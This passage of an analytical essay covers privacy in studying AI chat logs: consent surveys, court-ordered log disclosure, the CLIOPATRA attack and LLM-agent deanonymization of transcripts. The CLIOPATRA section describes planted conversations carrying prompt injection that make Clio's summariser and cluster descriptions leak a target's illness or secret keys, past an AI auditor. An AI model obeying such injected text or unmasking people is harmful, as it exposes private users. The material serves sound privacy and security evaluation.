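The methods described so far are meant to make it safe to learn from private conversations. Some objections would remain even if those methods worked perfectly, because people tell an assistant things to get help, not to inform the public.

### Why removing a name is not enough

Contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's idea that information should flow according to the norms of the setting where people share it, applies even when nobody can be identified. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists five things that define a flow of information: the kind of information, whom it concerns, who sends it, who receives it, and on what terms, such as with consent or in confidence. A change in any of these can make a proper flow improper. A patient who tells her doctor how much she drinks would expect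 him to tell a specialist, but not a company that sells gin. Even if the company received her account without her name and could not identify her, she could object that she had described her drinking to get treatment, not to help sell gin.

Tran and colleagues tested how people judge the sharing of ChatGPT conversations. They showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which someone had shared the user's conversations. The researchers randomly varied the recipient, its location, the purpose, and which conversations it received. They also varied whether anyone had asked or told the user, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether personal details remained in them. Participants rated each scenario from 0 to 100 for appropriateness and for how much it would concern them. Across all 9,000 judgments, the average ratings were 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern.

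The starting point for the researchers' statistical model was a US hospital that receives all of a user's conversations to improve people's experience of AI. The hospital asks for consent first, and the conversations are anonymous and free of personal details. The model then estimates how each change affects the appropriateness rating:

| Scenario | Appropriateness (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Starting point, with every safeguard | 41.4 |
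| Nobody tells the user about the collection | −4.2 |
| Personal details remain | −2.0 |
| Conversations are not anonymous | −1.4 |
| A big technology company receives them | +1.3 (not significant) |
| The purpose is a public dataset for AI research | +0.1 (not significant) |

The estimated rating was below the midpoint of the scale even with all three safeguards, and removing them lowered it by less than eight points. Ratings were about the same whether users were told about the collection or asked for their consent.

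These results support the claim that removing names is not enough, but they fit the rest of contextual integrity theory less well. The theory implies that the recipient and purpose should matter, yet participants rated sharing with an insurance company about the same as sharing with a hospital, and sharing for advertising about the same as sharing for research. Tran and colleagues suggest that users may object to any sharing, or that the scenarios missed the distinctions they care about. Participants may also have skimmed the thirty nearly identical paragraphs. In a pilot, the researchers required at least five seconds on each one, but they dropped the rule because participants disliked it.

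Another part of the survey fits the theory better. Participants were fairly willing to let a chatbot use their chat history to personalize its answers (62.9 out of 100), but not to let anyone use it to improve moderation on their social media (32.6).

Participants judged the sharing of whole conversations, and none of the scenarios described an aggregate insight. The survey is therefore much better evidence against publishing transcripts than against publishing counts.

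### What users know about their data

In the same survey, 82% of participants called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and they considered them more sensitive than emails. On average they doubted that their conversations would stay private, yet 47% had asked ChatGPT for health or wellness advice and 35% had discussed their finances.

Many users also know little about what companies do with their conversations. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues surveyed 211 UK users for *Hoovered up as a data point*. Only 40% had heard that a company's staff might read chats, although 91% thought it possible. About 29% knew they could opt out of training, and 7% had done so. More than a third wrongly believed that opting out would remove what a model had already learned from them.

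*From Awareness to Practice*, by Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, surveyed 267 US users recruited through social media and acquaintances. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants averaged 2.4 when asked whether they reviewed chatbots' privacy policies or terms, and 2.0 when asked whether they trusted chatbots to handle their data securely and responsibly.

Companies nevertheless rely on those policies as evidence of consent. In August 2026, OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the plaintiff had accepted terms allowing it to disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Her acceptance may give OpenAI a good legal defence, but it is weak evidence of what she expected when she typed her prompts.

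### Confiding without legal privilege

People tell AI assistants things they would otherwise tell a doctor or lawyer. Those professionals are obliged to keep what they hear confidential, and privilege often prevents a court from forcing them to reveal what a client said. Conversations with an AI assistant have no comparable protection.

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive under investigation for fraud, asked Claude about possible defence strategies and later argued that these exchanges were privileged. A federal judge in New York rejected that argument in February 2026. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) reports that the judge reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to consult it. The ruling covered about 31 documents, including reports on Heppner's defence strategy, according to *Think before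 you chat* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026).

AI companies do not treat conversations as a doctor would. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the policies, help pages and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026, but did not examine what the companies do in practice. All five train on consumer conversations by default and reserve the right to have people read them. With at least two of them, clicking thumbs up or thumbs down can override a user's training opt-out for the whole conversation. Conversations read by a reviewer can be stored for up to three years after the user deletes them. OpenAI had also begun testing advertisements that could draw on past chats.

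Christakis found no "landscape of abuse", and accepts that all five companies' promises not to sell users' data are genuine. The objection is that users depend on promises that companies can revise. The proposed remedy, Sealed Mode, is a separate, clearly labelled place for sensitive conversations, starting with health. Christakis, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, lists six protections:

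- no training on the conversations
- a separate memory that the user can view and delete
- no advertising
- rapid deletion by default
- human access only in exceptional, recorded cases
- strict access controls with independent review

Sealed hardware could enforce some of these limits. In May 2026, Meta launched Incognito Chat, a WhatsApp mode that uses this hardware to prevent Meta from reading users' conversations with its assistant. Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* calls it the first mass-market version of Sealed Mode.

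OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants the law to protect conversations with AI as it protects those with doctors and lawyers. Christakis replies that a company can't credibly ask courts to keep outsiders away from conversations that it freely reuses itself. By the same argument, a company that wants this protection for its users would need a good reason to pool their conversations and analyse them for anyone else's benefit.

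### Court orders and theft

A stored conversation can also reach people whom neither the user nor the company chose. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems, and other publishers and authors also sued. They wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs to find out how often it reproduced their work. In May 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer conversations indefinitely, including those that users had deleted, according to *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025).

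The next dispute was over a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only those involving the plaintiffs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. Wang thought that removing these details and restricting the use of the evidence through a protective order would be enough to protect users.

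The court also distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phones the police had tapped, because users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" (quoted in Mondaq's *OpenAI loses privacy gambit*). This reasoning conflicts with contextual integrity, under which a person who gives information to one recipient for one purpose has not agreed to every later use. Most of these users also had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

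In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The publishers had therefore won the argument over users' privacy. In July, they asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence. The copyright claims were still awaiting a ruling in November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

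Most of this dispute reveals little about the risks of pooling conversations, because OpenAI's ordinary logs would have existed even if nobody had wanted to study them. The Ukrainian article *OpenAI Hid Evidence in the ChatGPT Copyright Case* (Sizov, 2026) reports a more relevant allegation by the publishers, that before the suit OpenAI had assembled about 78 million anonymised conversations to measure possible copyright infringement. If this is true, a collection made for internal analysis became something the publishers could demand.

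US law gives users more protection against the police. Stanford CIS (2026) argues that prompts and replies already count as the "contents of electronic communications" under federal law, which would generally require investigators to get a warrant. But Christakis warns in Part 2 of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026) that investigators could use some warrants to identify everyone who typed a particular prompt. A company that had already sorted its conversations by subject could comply more easily.

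Investigators found Heppner's exchanges on his own devices, so deleting the company's copy would not have helped him. Waldvogel and De Vynck identified 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs, and report that in criminal cases users have often let the police look at their logs. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to authorities in the second half of 2025, which is a small number but over four times the figure for the same period a year earlier.

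Stored conversations can be exposed through theft or error as well as by warrant. Tran and colleagues note that in 2024 the chatbot provider WotNot left more than 340,000 private chat logs in unprotected cloud storage. Mireshghallah and Li report that more than 225,000 OpenAI login details appeared on criminal marketplaces. Neither these incidents nor the accidental publication of chats through share links involved collections made for public research. But attackers have more chances to steal conversations when more copies exist and are kept longer.

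### Whether people would ask less

People who expect a company to analyse their conversations may avoid asking about an illness or an abusive partner. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that users "would be chilled" without privacy protections. Christakis writes that uncertainty about confidentiality makes people censor themselves and avoid some of the most valuable uses of AI.

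This is plausible, but the surveys above don't measure it. A good test would compare what similar people ask when they do and don't expect analysis. The UK survey found that 27% of users had removed sensitive information from prompts, which could reflect ordinary caution about the company or hackers. In the US survey, 70% were uncomfortable sharing medical information with a chatbot, but nearly half of Tran and colleagues' participants had sought health advice despite their doubts about privacy. WildChat's users revealed passport numbers and access keys after agreeing to publication, although people who minded publication had probably stayed away.

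When Christakis asked all five chatbots whether unpublished academic ideas could leak to other users, every answer rated the risk very low or extremely low but included precautions. DeepSeek's answer included advice against sharing any idea the user "wouldn't be comfortable seeing on a public blog". A researcher who followed this advice would get less help, and any reusable finding in her work would never enter the conversation log.

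If people do hold back, published usage patterns will also be misleading. A fall in questions about domestic violence could mean that fewer people needed help or that fewer dared to ask.

### What total secrecy would cost

These objections are much weaker against aggregate insights. Anthropic's finding that about 6% of conversations were requests for personal guidance describes so many people that it exposes none of them. In terms of contextual integrity, it is a different kind of information, and its subject is a population instead of a person. The same distinction already exists in medicine, where doctors keep patients' secrets but health authorities publish how many people caught measles.

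Statistics about many people can harm a group without identifying anyone in it. If insurers learned that people in one occupation often asked about back pain, they might raise premiums for all of them. Even a harmless count requires a program to read conversations that people considered private. A company could reduce the risk by extracting the facets soon after each conversation and then deleting the transcript, provided it had no other reason to keep it. It could also let users exclude their conversations from such studies. Even if it did both, it should not publish a reusable finding from one person's conversation without asking her.

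Refusing to publish aggregates wouldn't make conversations confidential. Companies would still review them, train on them and learn from them, while the public would lose access to the findings. Outsiders would not know, for example, that Claude was more sycophantic in conversations about spirituality than in others. Users also seem to object to some uses more than others. In Malki and colleagues' survey, 74% of participants were not at all or only slightly concerned about companies training models on their chats. Someone who wants confidentiality would gain more from limits on what companies keep and reuse than from a ban on publishing aggregates.

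Health conversations are the hardest case because the argument for something like Sealed Mode is strongest for them, but the public also has a strong interest in knowing how often assistants give dangerous medical advice. A system like the one Google uses for Recorder could count such answers without letting the company running the assistant see what any patient said.

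## Whether layered safeguards withstand a deliberate attacker

Clio relies on layered AI safeguards, while Urania, the system from Liu and colleagues, has a mathematical guarantee. The difference matters most when an attacker writes conversations designed to expose another user's secrets. Anthropic's 2024 tests did not include such an attack.

*CLIOPATRA* describes the first such attack. Peter Kairouz, one of its three authors, also worked on Urania, so the paper's preference for formal guarantees is unsurprising.

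### How planted conversations reach a target

In one of the paper's invented examples, someone asks an assistant about their father, a 47-year-old man with a history of lung cancer who has difficulty breathing. An attacker knows his age, his sex and one symptom, perhaps from a friend, and wants to learn his disease. She also knows which models Clio uses and the smallest cluster it will publish, and she has a list of 47 diseases he might have. She can read everything Clio publishes and can open accounts and chat like any other user, but she can't see other people's conversations.

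She uses these accounts to plant conversations that repeat the details she knows. Their embeddings should be close to those of his conversations, so Clio should put them in the same cluster and analyse them together. The planted conversations also contain text meant to make Clio's models repeat what they should leave out. This technique, called prompt injection, works because language models can't reliably distinguish the material they are processing from the instructions they should follow.

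If Clio publishes only clusters of at least 50 conversations, an attacker can plant 49 that are likely to be grouped with her target's. Clio then publishes a description of the cluster only if the target's conversation brings it to 50. The threshold is supposed to protect small groups, but here a published description is a sign that he is in the data. The attacker looks for a description that matches what she already knows about him and checks whether it mentions a disease.

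The researchers attacked their own copy of Clio rather than Anthropic's live system. They added an artificial medical conversation to 1,000 real ones from WildChat, ran the attack, and repeated this for 100 targets. They built versions of the copy with four families of models. The Claude version used Haiku 3 for the first summaries, as Anthropic did in 2024, and Sonnet 4.5 for the cluster descriptions, because Anthropic had retired the original model.

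### What the attack extracted

| Result when the attacker knows one symptom | Qwen | Gemma | LLaMA | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted conversations joined the target's cluster | 89% | 46% | 52% | 43% |
| Correct disease, using a text search | 71% | 37% | 37% | 34% |
| Correct disease, using an AI model to read the descriptions | 81% | 44% | 42% | 39% |
| Targets for whom a cautious attacker gave an answer | 65% | 19% | 20% | 17% |
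| Share of the cautious answers that were correct | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An AI model that saw only the age, sex and symptom guessed the disease correctly for 22% of the targets. The attacker in the second row guesses the same way whenever the published descriptions don't help, so the figures in that row overstate what Clio revealed. With Claude, 17 of the 34 correct answers came from descriptions and the other 17 from guessing. The 65% in the paper's abstract comes from Qwen, a model Clio's prompts weren't designed for.

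The last two rows are more worrying for Anthropic. A cautious attacker answers only when a matching description names a disease, and with Claude she was right all 17 times. Seventeen cases are too few to establish perfect accuracy, since a method that is right 84% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting all 17 right. But guessing was right for only 23.5% of the same people. Because she answers only when a description names a disease, she also knows which answers to trust and could act on them.

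Much of the private information leaked in the first summaries, before the planted conversations had any effect. Claude was instructed to leave out private details, but its summaries included the target's disease in 49% of cases and the target's sex in 53%. Anthropic has said it plans to use its latest models in Clio. A newer model might omit more private details or follow planted instructions less often, but *CLIOPATRA* did not test this.

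Clio's prompts mention names and phone numbers but not illnesses, and one could object that a disease is not private unless something connects it to a person. The researchers reply that the 2024 paper promised much broader protection. They also tested information that the prompts clearly forbid, using 100 artificial coding requests that each contained a company name and a secret access key. An attacker who knew the company name and the type of app extracted 56 of the keys from the Claude version. The other 44 keys never reached the first summary, so in this test every key that got past the first safeguard also got past the clustering and the instructions for writing descriptions. However, the requests said that the key must appear exactly as written, which probably made the summariser more likely to copy it, and the programmer at Pell made no such request when she pasted in her log.

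The attack weakened as the researchers added conversations, because the planted ones were less likely to join the target's cluster. Even with five known symptoms, the cautious attacker's success against the Claude version fell from 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Both answers the attacker gave among 100,000 conversations were correct. That shows the attack can still work in a sample of that size, but two answers are too few to establish its accuracy, since two guesses with a 53% chance of being right, the paper's comparison figure, would both be correct 28% of the time. Anthropic's pilot studies each used about 250,000 conversations.

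### What automatic checks caught

The researchers left Clio's last safeguard, the AI auditor, out of these runs and tested it separately. They gave it 163 cluster descriptions from which the attack had extracted the correct disease, across all four model families. The auditor rejected none of them and gave 57.7% the top privacy score of 5. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor for every family made no difference.

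The auditor had done well in Anthropic's 2024 test, but here it assessed each detail separately and rated an age, a sex and a common illness as too general to identify anyone. In a sense this was reasonable, because thousands of 47-year-old men have lung cancer. The description exposes one of them only to the person who planted the other 49 conversations, and an auditor given only the description can't detect those. A more capable auditor therefore wouldn't necessarily do better. A check for nearly identical conversations might catch the attack, but the published design doesn't include one, and an attacker could try to evade it by varying her wording.

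Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that several safeguards can fail together. An attacker can cause this deliberately by writing text that affects each stage.

Simpler filters can stop simpler leaks. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted identifiable strings, such as invented email addresses and phone numbers, in about 60% of 3,000 artificial conversations. A program then clustered the conversations and described each cluster by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings, 50 (96.2%) had at least one in their descriptions. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings leaked, because each description quoted so few conversations.

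Mehta then dropped clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and filtered out text in recognisable formats, and no planted string leaked from the remaining 32 clusters. The minimum size can't explain much of this result, because all 32 clusters contained planted strings and only two clusters had avoided leaking in the earlier run. If the clusters were the same in both runs, at least 30 of the 32 would have leaked without the filter. The filter's patterns also included the format of the planted strings, which made them easy to catch. *CanaryBench* is good evidence against quoting users in published summaries, but it can't show how well Clio works, because Clio's models write new text and Mehta's test had no active attacker.

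*CLIOPATRA* also tested its attack on a version of Urania. At ε = 25, the formal guarantee is practically worthless, but the cautious attacker's accuracy still fell to between 15% and 51% because the added noise could put the wrong disease in a description.

### The privacy standard Anthropic set itself

Anthropic published a threat model in August 2026, a document that states which attacks its released data should withstand. It borrows three criteria from a draft by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) treat data as safely anonymous if it passes all three:

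- No record isolation: the data contains no combination of details that belongs to only one person.
- No linkage: nobody can match a record to information about the same person elsewhere.
- No inference: nobody can use the data to draw a specific, meaningful conclusion about a person that general knowledge would not support.

Clio publishes descriptions of groups, so the third criterion matters most. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company reports that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. An internal report shows that five of the six engineers together earn €480,000, so anyone with both reports can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. The attacker in *CLIOPATRA* similarly combines a cluster description with the conversations she planted.

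Anthropic bases its imagined attacker on guidance from the ICO, the UK data protection regulator. *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* describes a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who tries to identify someone using public sources and enquiries. Anthropic gives this person the best available AI models and full knowledge of Clio's methods. The attack succeeds if it reveals a private fact about an identifiable person, small group or organisation, so exposing Pell's unannounced product plans would count. The attacker doesn't always have to narrow the possibilities to one person to succeed. Anthropic considers it much worse to narrow a cluster about ending a relationship to twenty real people than to do the same with a cluster about swimming.

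Anthropic's version is narrower than the ICO's in that it limits the attacker's background information to what a member of the public could reasonably obtain. The ICO's examples of intruders include estranged partners and stalkers, and its guidance tells organisations to consider what relatives and colleagues already know. A former partner might well know a man's age and one of his symptoms, as *CLIOPATRA*'s attacker does, even if neither is online.

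### Two weeks at Imperial College London

Anthropic gave its threat model and the clusters from the research pilot to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The team had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with an offer of more, but could not identify users or break the threat model in any other way.

The team did find that when many people use the same software tool, a description can repeat enough of the tool's distinctive wording to identify it. They confidently linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic doesn't count this as a violation because the link doesn't connect the project to any particular person or organisation, and it removed nothing. In future studies, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, change how Claude writes descriptions, and try the Imperial method itself before releasing data.

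The audit is evidence that an outsider can't get much from these clusters. Unlike *CLIOPATRA*'s test, it covered the real system, including random sampling and the staff who read every cluster. But the audit team worked only from finished results, and nobody had planted conversations. Results from data that no one had attacked would look safe even if the pipeline were vulnerable to planted conversations. The audit and *CLIOPATRA* therefore don't contradict each other.

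### Who could plant the conversations

Anthropic judged that an attacker could plant conversations, but that doing so would take far more effort than the results were worth. The company announces the period a study covers only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling, form a large enough cluster, and pass both automatic and human review.

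The auditor's performance suggests that automatic review adds little protection. Human review is probably stronger, since someone reading a cluster about one middle-aged man's lungs might find it odd. *CLIOPATRA* includes a version of the attack disguised to get past such readers. With Claude, it worked on 25% of targets, compared with 26% for the undisguised version. Age, sex or symptoms appeared in about 15% of the disguised version's descriptions and in all of the undisguised version's. The paper measured the disguise by counting these details, and did not test whether human reviewers could spot the attack.

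Keeping a study's dates and questions secret works against strangers, but less well against people involved in the study, such as the research partners who write its questions. The only risk Anthropic considers from a malicious researcher is a harmful study design. Its staff would review such a study and run it on WildChat first. *CLIOPATRA* objects that a researcher, or someone the researcher knows, could also plant conversations.

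When the researchers reported the attack to Anthropic before publication, the company acknowledged the risk and said it was considering better filtering and tighter access to Clio. But the attack requires only reading Clio's output, and Anthropic has since published the pilot's clusters.

An attacker would also need many accounts, because Clio sets a minimum number of accounts too. Anthropic has found and banned automated accounts, which shows that people can create them in bulk but that the company sometimes catches them.

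Anthropic's plan for larger clusters should make the attack harder. If the minimum rose from 50 to 500, the attacker would need to plant ten times as many conversations. Clio also bases its description of each cluster on only 50 summaries, so in a cluster of 500 the target's summary would have a one-in-ten chance of being used.

### What random sampling protects

Sampling is Anthropic's best argument, because it works even if every AI safeguard fails. Suppose a study analyses one conversation in 400. To get 49 planted conversations into the sample, the attacker would have to write about 19,600. *CLIOPATRA* says that she might need millions, and that malicious users reportedly already operate on that scale. But however many she plants, the chance that the sample includes the target's conversation is still only one in 400. If the attack then worked 2% of the time, as it did among 100,000 conversations,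 her overall chance would be one in 20,000.

Random sampling provides a weak form of differential privacy. In 399 of every 400 possible samples, the target's conversation is absent and can't affect the result. Adding it to the full dataset can therefore change the probability of any result by at most 1/400, which means ε = 0 and δ = 0.0025. This δ is 2,500 times the usual one in a million. Someone with 20 conversations about an illness would also have almost a 5% chance of appearing in the sample, and further studies would raise that chance.

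Sampling should also make the attacker less certain. In *CLIOPATRA*'s experiments the target was always in the data, so a matching description almost certainly described him. In a real study he usually wouldn't be in the data, and a conversation from another man of the same age with the same symptom might be grouped with the planted ones instead. If nine other users matched her description equally well, a published disease would have only about a one-in-ten chance of being his. The attacker would do better against someone with more distinctive details. Only one company is called Pell, so an attacker looking for its secrets would have little reason to doubt a match.

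### Whether a rare success counts

*CLIOPATRA* treats the 2% as a serious breach because privacy should hold for every person in the data, including unusual ones. The EDPB's draft likewise considers data anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for everyone in it, and an attack can count as successful even if it identifies one person in a large dataset. The draft makes an exception when the attacker can't tell which of her answers is right, as when she correctly infers one employee's salary but doesn't know whose. The cautious attacker in *CLIOPATRA* can tell which of her answers are right, so the exception wouldn't protect Clio.

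But under the draft, the likelihood of identification needn't be zero, and methods that would take disproportionate time, cost and labour don't count. The ICO similarly excludes purely hypothetical risks. A method that reliably exposes 2% of the people it targets is very different from one with a one-in-20,000 chance of exposing anybody. The first would mean failing the EDPB's test if people were reasonably likely to use it, while Anthropic could plausibly call the second insignificant. Most of the disagreement about rare successes is therefore about sampling and access.

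Anthropic can't rely much on attackers' lack of interest. The EDPB's draft guidelines caution against using "lack of motivation" as a factor, although they allow organisations to weigh the value of the information against the effort of getting it. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make re-identification easier. An attacker could use a program to write 19,600 planted conversations, which would be a huge job for a person. The guidelines are still a draft, and the consultation on them ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

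### A test that would settle it

Having an outside team attack the live system would be an almost meaningless test of its safeguards, because the system samples conversations at random. At a rate of one conversation in 400, even a pipeline that exposed every target in the sample would expose only two or three of 1,000 targets on average, and could easily expose none by chance.

A better test would measure the AI safeguards and the sampling separately. Anthropic could insert artificial target conversations directly into a real sample of 250,000, along with planted conversations written by the outside team. A coin flip would decide whether each target conversation was included. Anthropic would use its current models and minimum cluster sizes, and the staff reviewing the clusters wouldn't know which study was the test. The attackers would report what they had learned about each person and how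 sure they were.

Leaving half the targets out of the data would show how often the attackers confidently attribute a fact to someone who isn't in it, which *CLIOPATRA* could not measure. The EDPB suggests a similar comparison, with and without a person's record, to test whether an inference depends on that person's data. Anthropic would have to check the results before showing them to the team, since a successful attack might also pull in a real user's conversation.

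A second experiment would test whether an attacker could get planted conversations into Anthropic's logs. The team would try to plant them through ordinary accounts, and Anthropic would count how many reached the logs before its abuse detection stopped them. Anthropic would also have to tell the team what fraction of conversations its studies sample.

If the attackers learned almost nothing from several hundred inserted targets, the AI safeguards would be good enough against this kind of attack, even without a formal guarantee. If the attackers still exposed 2% of them, users' protection would depend mainly on sampling and the difficulty of planting. Anthropic could then publish the sampling fraction so people could judge the remaining risk, or add noise and accept less detailed results.

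## Whether published transcripts can be kept anonymous

An attacker who wants to learn one man's illness from Clio has to plant dozens of conversations and hope that Anthropic's random sample includes the man's conversation. A published transcript is much easier to attack because anyone can download it. Identifying the speaker in a transcript without names used to take skill and patience, but an AI agent that can search the web can now identify at least some speakers in minutes.

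### Search logs and film ratings

In August 2006 AOL, then a large American internet provider, published about 21 million web searches for researchers, replacing account names with numbers. The searches came from 657,426 accounts over three months, according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006).

Reporters at The New York Times soon identified user 4417749 in the search data AOL had released. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes sold in a particular subdivision, and for several people with the surname Arnold. Many people could have made any one of these searches, but together they led the reporters to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow. She often looked up her friends' illnesses, according to the newspaper's account, which Schneier (2006) quotes in *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data*. eWEEK's *AOL Screw-up Causes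 Search Data Spill* reports that AOL called the release "a screw-up" and that other websites had already copied the data.

Netflix made a similar mistake when it published customers' film ratings without their names. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that an attacker who knew a few films someone had rated, and roughly when, could often find that person's record. Their method scores each anonymous record by how well it fits what the attacker knows. It gives rarely rated films more weight, because an obscure documentary narrows the search more than a blockbuster that thousands of customers may have rated. It accepts the best match only if it scores well above the second best.

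Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the Netflix test with AI agents in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. They gave the agent two ratings from one of 1,000 customers, after shifting the dates by up to three weeks and changing about half the scores by a star. GPT-5 found the right customer 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the original method and 53% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, every method succeeded at least 97% of the time. The bigger change is that the agents took less effort to use, because they worked from plain instructions and nobody had to design an algorithm.

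### The Anthropic interviews

On 4 December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 transcripts of interviews about using AI at work. A version of Claude had interviewed each participant for 10 to 15 minutes. Anthropic recruited the participants through crowdworking sites: 1,000 from a range of occupations, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Anthropic (2025) reported that all of them had consented to the public release of their transcripts. The company hoped the transcripts would help people understand how relationships between humans and AI are changing. It removed some identifying details before publishing them.

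The interviews differ from ordinary sessions with an assistant, but in both, the AI may keep asking for more detail. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist, points out in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* that people questioned this way reveal things gradually and may not realise how much they have shared.

The scientists' interviews began with a request to describe a recent research project from first idea to final output. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) tested whether these descriptions could be matched to published work. An AI model picked out 24 scientists who seemed to be discussing a publication. An agent with web search then looked for matching papers and theses, and rated its confidence in each. Seven interviews received the highest rating, and Li confirmed the matches for six of them by comparing methods,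 results, timing and teams. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

A match with a thesis identified the speaker because a thesis has one author, but a match with a joint paper only narrowed the possibilities to its authors. Li had no list of participants to check the answers against. AI models may refuse a direct request to unmask someone, but this is a weak obstacle because a user can ask for a paper on a particular subject instead, which is also an ordinary research request.

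Li told Anthropic about the problem the day after the release. She suggested that it take the data down, at least temporarily, explain the risk to participants and ask for their consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic then clarified in the dataset's description that consent covered raw transcripts, but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. A spokesperson told Northeastern University that Anthropic follows "rigorous de-identification protocols" in research where people expect anonymity.

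Participants clearly agreed to publication, but it is much less clear that they agreed to be identified. In the general workforce interviews, the AI interviewer promised that anything people shared "won't be personally attributed to you". Anthropic kept this promise narrowly, by attaching no names to the transcripts, but a participant could reasonably have understood it to mean that nobody would find out who she was. The full consent process might settle what participants understood, but Anthropic has not disclosed it.

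Many participants had reasons to want anonymity. Li found scientists who doubted their own technical skills, criticised colleagues, or described uses of AI that might break a journal's rules. In the general workforce group, 69% mentioned the stigma of using AI at work, and one fact-checker told the interviewer, "I don't tell anyone my process".

Anthropic's later terms give participants more choice. For interviews completed since 23 March 2026, the company may publish responses without identifying details, "consistent with the choices you make during a session". *What 81,000 people want from AI* drew on 80,508 interviews, and Anthropic staff checked each quotation by hand for identifying details before publishing it.

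### How many people an attacker can find

Researchers measure these attacks by precision, the share of the attacker's identifications that are correct, and recall, the share of all targets she correctly identifies. If she names 20 of 100 targets and gets 18 right, her precision is 90% and her recall is 18%.

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used an agent to try to identify the scientists in 33 of the interviews. The agent named 11 people and gave no answer for the other 22. Like Li, the researchers had to judge the matches themselves, and they judged nine of the 11 correct, a precision of 82%.

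The researchers needed people whose identities they could check, so they used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names and links, and had an agent search the web for the person. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 (67% recall), and 90% of the identifications it made were correct (90% precision). For two smaller groups of Reddit users, recall was between 25% and 52% and precision between 72% and 90%. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

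Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their own CVs are easier to find than most pseudonymous users. An account's posting history also contains much more information than one conversation. In another experiment, they tried to match users' posts in Reddit's main film forum with their posts in specialist ones. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

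Publishing each conversation separately should therefore be safer than letting readers group conversations by user, as WildChat's scrambled IP addresses do. But an attacker may be able to regroup them. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested an attacker who already has some of a person's conversations and tries to recognise new ones. The attacker recognised at least one new conversation for up to about 10% of WildChat users and for 50% to 75% of users in SWE-chat, the collection of coding sessions. At the setting that produced these results, the attacker also wrongly matched a conversation from one in ten people whose earlier conversations the attacker did not have.

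The SWE-chat result covers only about 30 developers. They probably returned to the same projects, so the subject matter may have revealed who many of them were. If the programmer at Pell published one session under her own name, an attacker might link it to an anonymous session about the same software, but it would be harder to link it to a conversation about her health.

*AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, October 2026) reports a larger test with known answers. Wen and Li found 822 people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people take questions from the public, and collected facts from the web pages those people had linked to. An AI model used the facts to write an invented interview with each person, in the style of Anthropic's interviews, and the researchers removed any names. Human judges could not tell the invented interviews from real ones.

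Wen and Li tested 15 combinations of models and settings, and hid any search results that came from r/IAmA. The five best combinations identified 47.0% to 48.3% of the people. Three models could identify 15% to 28% even without web search, using what they had learned in training.

These scores are generous, because a system could suggest several names and get credit if any of them was right. However, an attacker could use the systems' own confidence ratings to discard most of the wrong names without checking them. For six of the systems, 18% to 45% of all suggested names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those rated high or very high confidence.

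### Why most users are harder to find

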